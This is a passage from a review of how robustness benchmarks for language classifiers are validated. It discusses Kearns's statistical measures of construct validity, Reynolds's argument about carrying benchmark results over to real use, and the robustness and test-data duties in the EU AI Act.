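The recent period contains only 80 papers, so an empty category proves little. If 2% of all papers address a concern, a random sample of 80 would miss it about a fifth of the time (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). The fall from 8.5% to 2.5% is a drop from 15 papers to 2. Research on artifacts has also continued, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's work on leftover cues shows. It would be wrong to call this research abandoned, but Dhar and colleagues' description of it as "less visible" is fair.

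Their analysis of checklists is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on a sample. Researchers who submit papers to the main language-processing conferences or to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have to fill in a checklist. Both checklists cover data splits and the limits of the paper's claims, but neither has an item on construct validity, artifacts or the choice between typical and adversarial test data. A researcher could therefore complete either one for a robustness paper without saying what real text the test set represents.

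### Measuring construct validity statistically

Two recent proposals would make it easier to check whether a benchmark score supports a claim. One, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), is a master's thesis by a co-author of the 445-benchmark review. It borrows two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

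Kearns applied these ideas to 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Scores on different sets tended to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.64, partly because larger models do better at nearly everything. After Kearns subtracted the effect of model size, the correlation fell to 0.48.

The thesis then explains the scores by a few underlying abilities, each of which depends on model size. In a conventional analysis, a single general ability accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general ability mostly reflected model size. But the percentages were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) in a version that left out size and only rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, so the rescaling probably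 explains most of the change.

Kearns's model also predicted scores on a withheld set of questions with a smaller average error than an existing method, 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single set of questions accounted for about 70% of it. The thesis shows how to carry out such an analysis, but it does not show that Kearns's model predicts scores better than the existing method.

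A robustness researcher would need scores for many models on several robustness tests, along with their ordinary accuracy. Suppose that two robustness tests have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and that each has a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. The correlation that remains after allowing for accuracy is

(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.28,

so the two tests share little beyond what accuracy already measures. This is a real possibility, given how closely consistency followed accuracy in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study.

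However, tests can agree with each other without being representative. If every sentiment test leaves out implied opinions, their results may agree almost perfectly and all be misleading about customer emails. Kearns acknowledges that the BIG-Bench puzzles are contrived and unlike real tasks.

### When a result carries over to a new setting

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, addresses this gap between test and use. Reynolds calls an inference "projectible" if there is good reason to extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit more than one generalisation. A perfect score on IMDB fits both "this model understands opinions" and "this model recognises opinion words", and testing on more IMDB reviews won't show which is right.

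Reynolds mainly argues that combining two sound studies doesn't always produce a sound conclusion. Suppose that in one study a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and in another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a search-based product. The final memos could still be unreliable if the product misses an important case on a fifth of requests. Neither study would detect this, because the first did not test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

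Reynolds proposes that evaluators expose such gaps by describing the test and the intended use under the same five headings. For a company that relies on an SST-2 robustness test, the comparison might look like this.

| Heading | Robustness test | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a classifier alone | the classifier plus staff who read what it flags |
| Population | sentences from film reviews, none neutral | every email from customers |
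| Conditions | synonym swaps by a program | typing errors, quoted replies, mixed topics |
| Outcome | share of labels that change | complaints that nobody answers |
| Period | the day of the test | the next six months |

Every row differs, and each difference needs its own evidence. The company could also skip the benchmark and test the whole process on a sample of its own emails. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local test supports the decision without showing that the benchmark predicted anything.

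The argument implies that a researcher who wants to claim a model resists new kinds of change should keep at least one entire type of alteration out of development. For instance, a defence tuned on misspellings and synonym swaps should be tested on paraphrases. A defence can fail on edits it wasn't trained on, as when Gupta and colleagues' attack detector, trained on TextFooler's edits, missed most of BAE's.

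Researchers should also publish results for individual items. If δᵢ is the change in the score on item i after an alteration, reports usually give the average of δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel out. The average of |δᵢ| shows how much the item scores moved in either direction. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The median net change was 0.7 points, but the median movement per item was 6.8 points. An item that the model gets wrong both times counts as no change in either measure, so a robustness report should also include ordinary accuracy.

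Meeting these demands takes a lot of work. Reynolds's worked example, a test of a legal assistant with made-up results, uses 400 requests and several teams of lawyers. In one condition, only 2 of 200 final memos are defective after the alteration. The true rate could still be as high as 3.11%, just above the firm's limit of 3%, so Reynolds classes the result as unresolved, not as evidence of robustness. Few published robustness tests set in advance the limit needed for such a judgment.

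### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

EU law will soon require some companies to make this kind of argument. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and classifying emergency calls.

The article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. Its cybersecurity requirements also include measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. A company that tested only random typos, or only adversarial attacks, would therefore cover only part of what the article requires.

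But the Act doesn't specify a benchmark, metric or passing score. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and leaves the technical detail largely to European standards. Article 51, which Kearns quotes, lets regulators use "indicators and benchmarks" to identify the most capable general-purpose models, also without specifying which indicators or benchmarks to use.

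Article 10 requires test sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and to take account of the setting in which people will use it. A test set of tidy written sentences that name the emergency would be hard to defend for a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Callers speak in fragments, transcripts contain errors, and a caller may say "he won't wake up" without naming an illness. The Act doesn't specify how a company should show that its test set is representative enough.

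These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).
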